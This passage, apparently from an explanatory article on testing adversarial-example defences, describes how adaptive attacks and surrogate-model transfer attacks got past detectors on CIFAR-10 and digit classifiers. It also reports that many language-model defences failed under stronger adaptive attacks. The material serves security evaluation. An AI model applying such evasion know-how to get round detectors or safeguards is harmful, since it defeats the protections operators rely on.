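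They then found that the measure of variation changed over such a wide range that the search couldn't balance it against the other goals. They replaced it with the simpler goal of fooling many fixed versions of the network at once, each with different parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector forced them to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though these were still invisible. They considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

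If the testers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack. Designers of a defence have less reason than outsiders to keep trying, so their own failed attacks are weak evidence that the defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that many defences for language models failed against stronger adaptive attacks despite good results in their original tests.

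### How much the test attacker should know

Adaptive tests usually give the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence. This is close to the real situation for a classifier that ships inside a browser or an antivirus product, but for a model on a server it assumes that these details have already leaked.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results suggest that an operator gains very little by keeping a detector's parameters secret. They tested an attacker who knew what kind of detector the operator used but had neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker trained a similar system on other data and attacked that. When the detector worked by switching off random parts of the network, 90% of the resulting digits also fooled the operator's system. Making the changes to the digits 15% larger raised this to 98%.

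Eykholt and colleagues object that tests that give the attacker full knowledge of the target separate the model from the system around it. An attacker normally has to learn about the target first, which often involves unusual queries that an operator could notice. The standard test supplies this information at the start, so it doesn't measure whether a defence makes the information harder to obtain. Eykholt and colleagues counted 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox, and every one either filtered inputs or changed the model.

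This is a good argument against using robust accuracy to measure a whole product's security. A server model with a robust accuracy of 0% may still be hard to attack if outsiders can't get a good surrogate and the operator reviews suspicious accounts. It is a weaker argument against the tests themselves, because the protections Eykholt and colleagues have in mind depend on seeing the attacker develop the attack, and an attacker with a suitable surrogate develops it elsewhere. An operator could test the model with full knowledge of it, then separately measure how much access, time and exposure an outsider would need to obtain that knowledge. If the model leaked, only the second measurement would need repeating.
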